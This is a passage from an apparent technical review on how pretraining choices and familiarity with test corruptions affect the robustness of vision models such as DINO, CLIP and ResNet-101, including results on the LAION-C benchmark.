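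The choice of starting network had a much larger effect than matching. With ordinary fine-tuning, DINO scored 11 to 12 points higher than ResNet-101 on noise and blur. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different architectures and training settings. But both networks had learned from ImageNet, DINO without labels and ResNet-101 with them, so a larger image collection cannot explain the difference. After matching, DINO also beat CLIP on noise and blur, although CLIP had learned from far more images. CLIP did better only on masked images.

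The networks in Lu's experiments started from random weights, with no outside pretraining, so the gains from the curriculum must come from the training schedule and the denoiser. These results give little evidence of what the same schedule would add to the published DINOv2, which had already been trained on a far larger collection of images.

For models trained on web images, it is harder to tell general robustness from familiarity with the test corruptions. Li and colleagues measured the distance between image collections with a score that compares their feature distributions and is zero when these are identical. The distance from LAION was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their own benchmark, LAION-C. The new images are therefore less familiar, and models scored much lower on them. The lower scores reflect the severity of the distortions as well as their unfamiliarity, because the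 group set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

Familiarity with the distortions only partly explains why large models are robust. The six distortions in LAION-C include mosaics made of other pictures and images cut into bent vertical strips, which are rare even on the web. The best models still matched or outperformed the best of 19 human observers on them. Nine models pretrained on the same two billion images also varied far more in their scores on LAION-C than on older tests, so the pretraining images alone do not determine how well a model handles an unfamiliar distortion.
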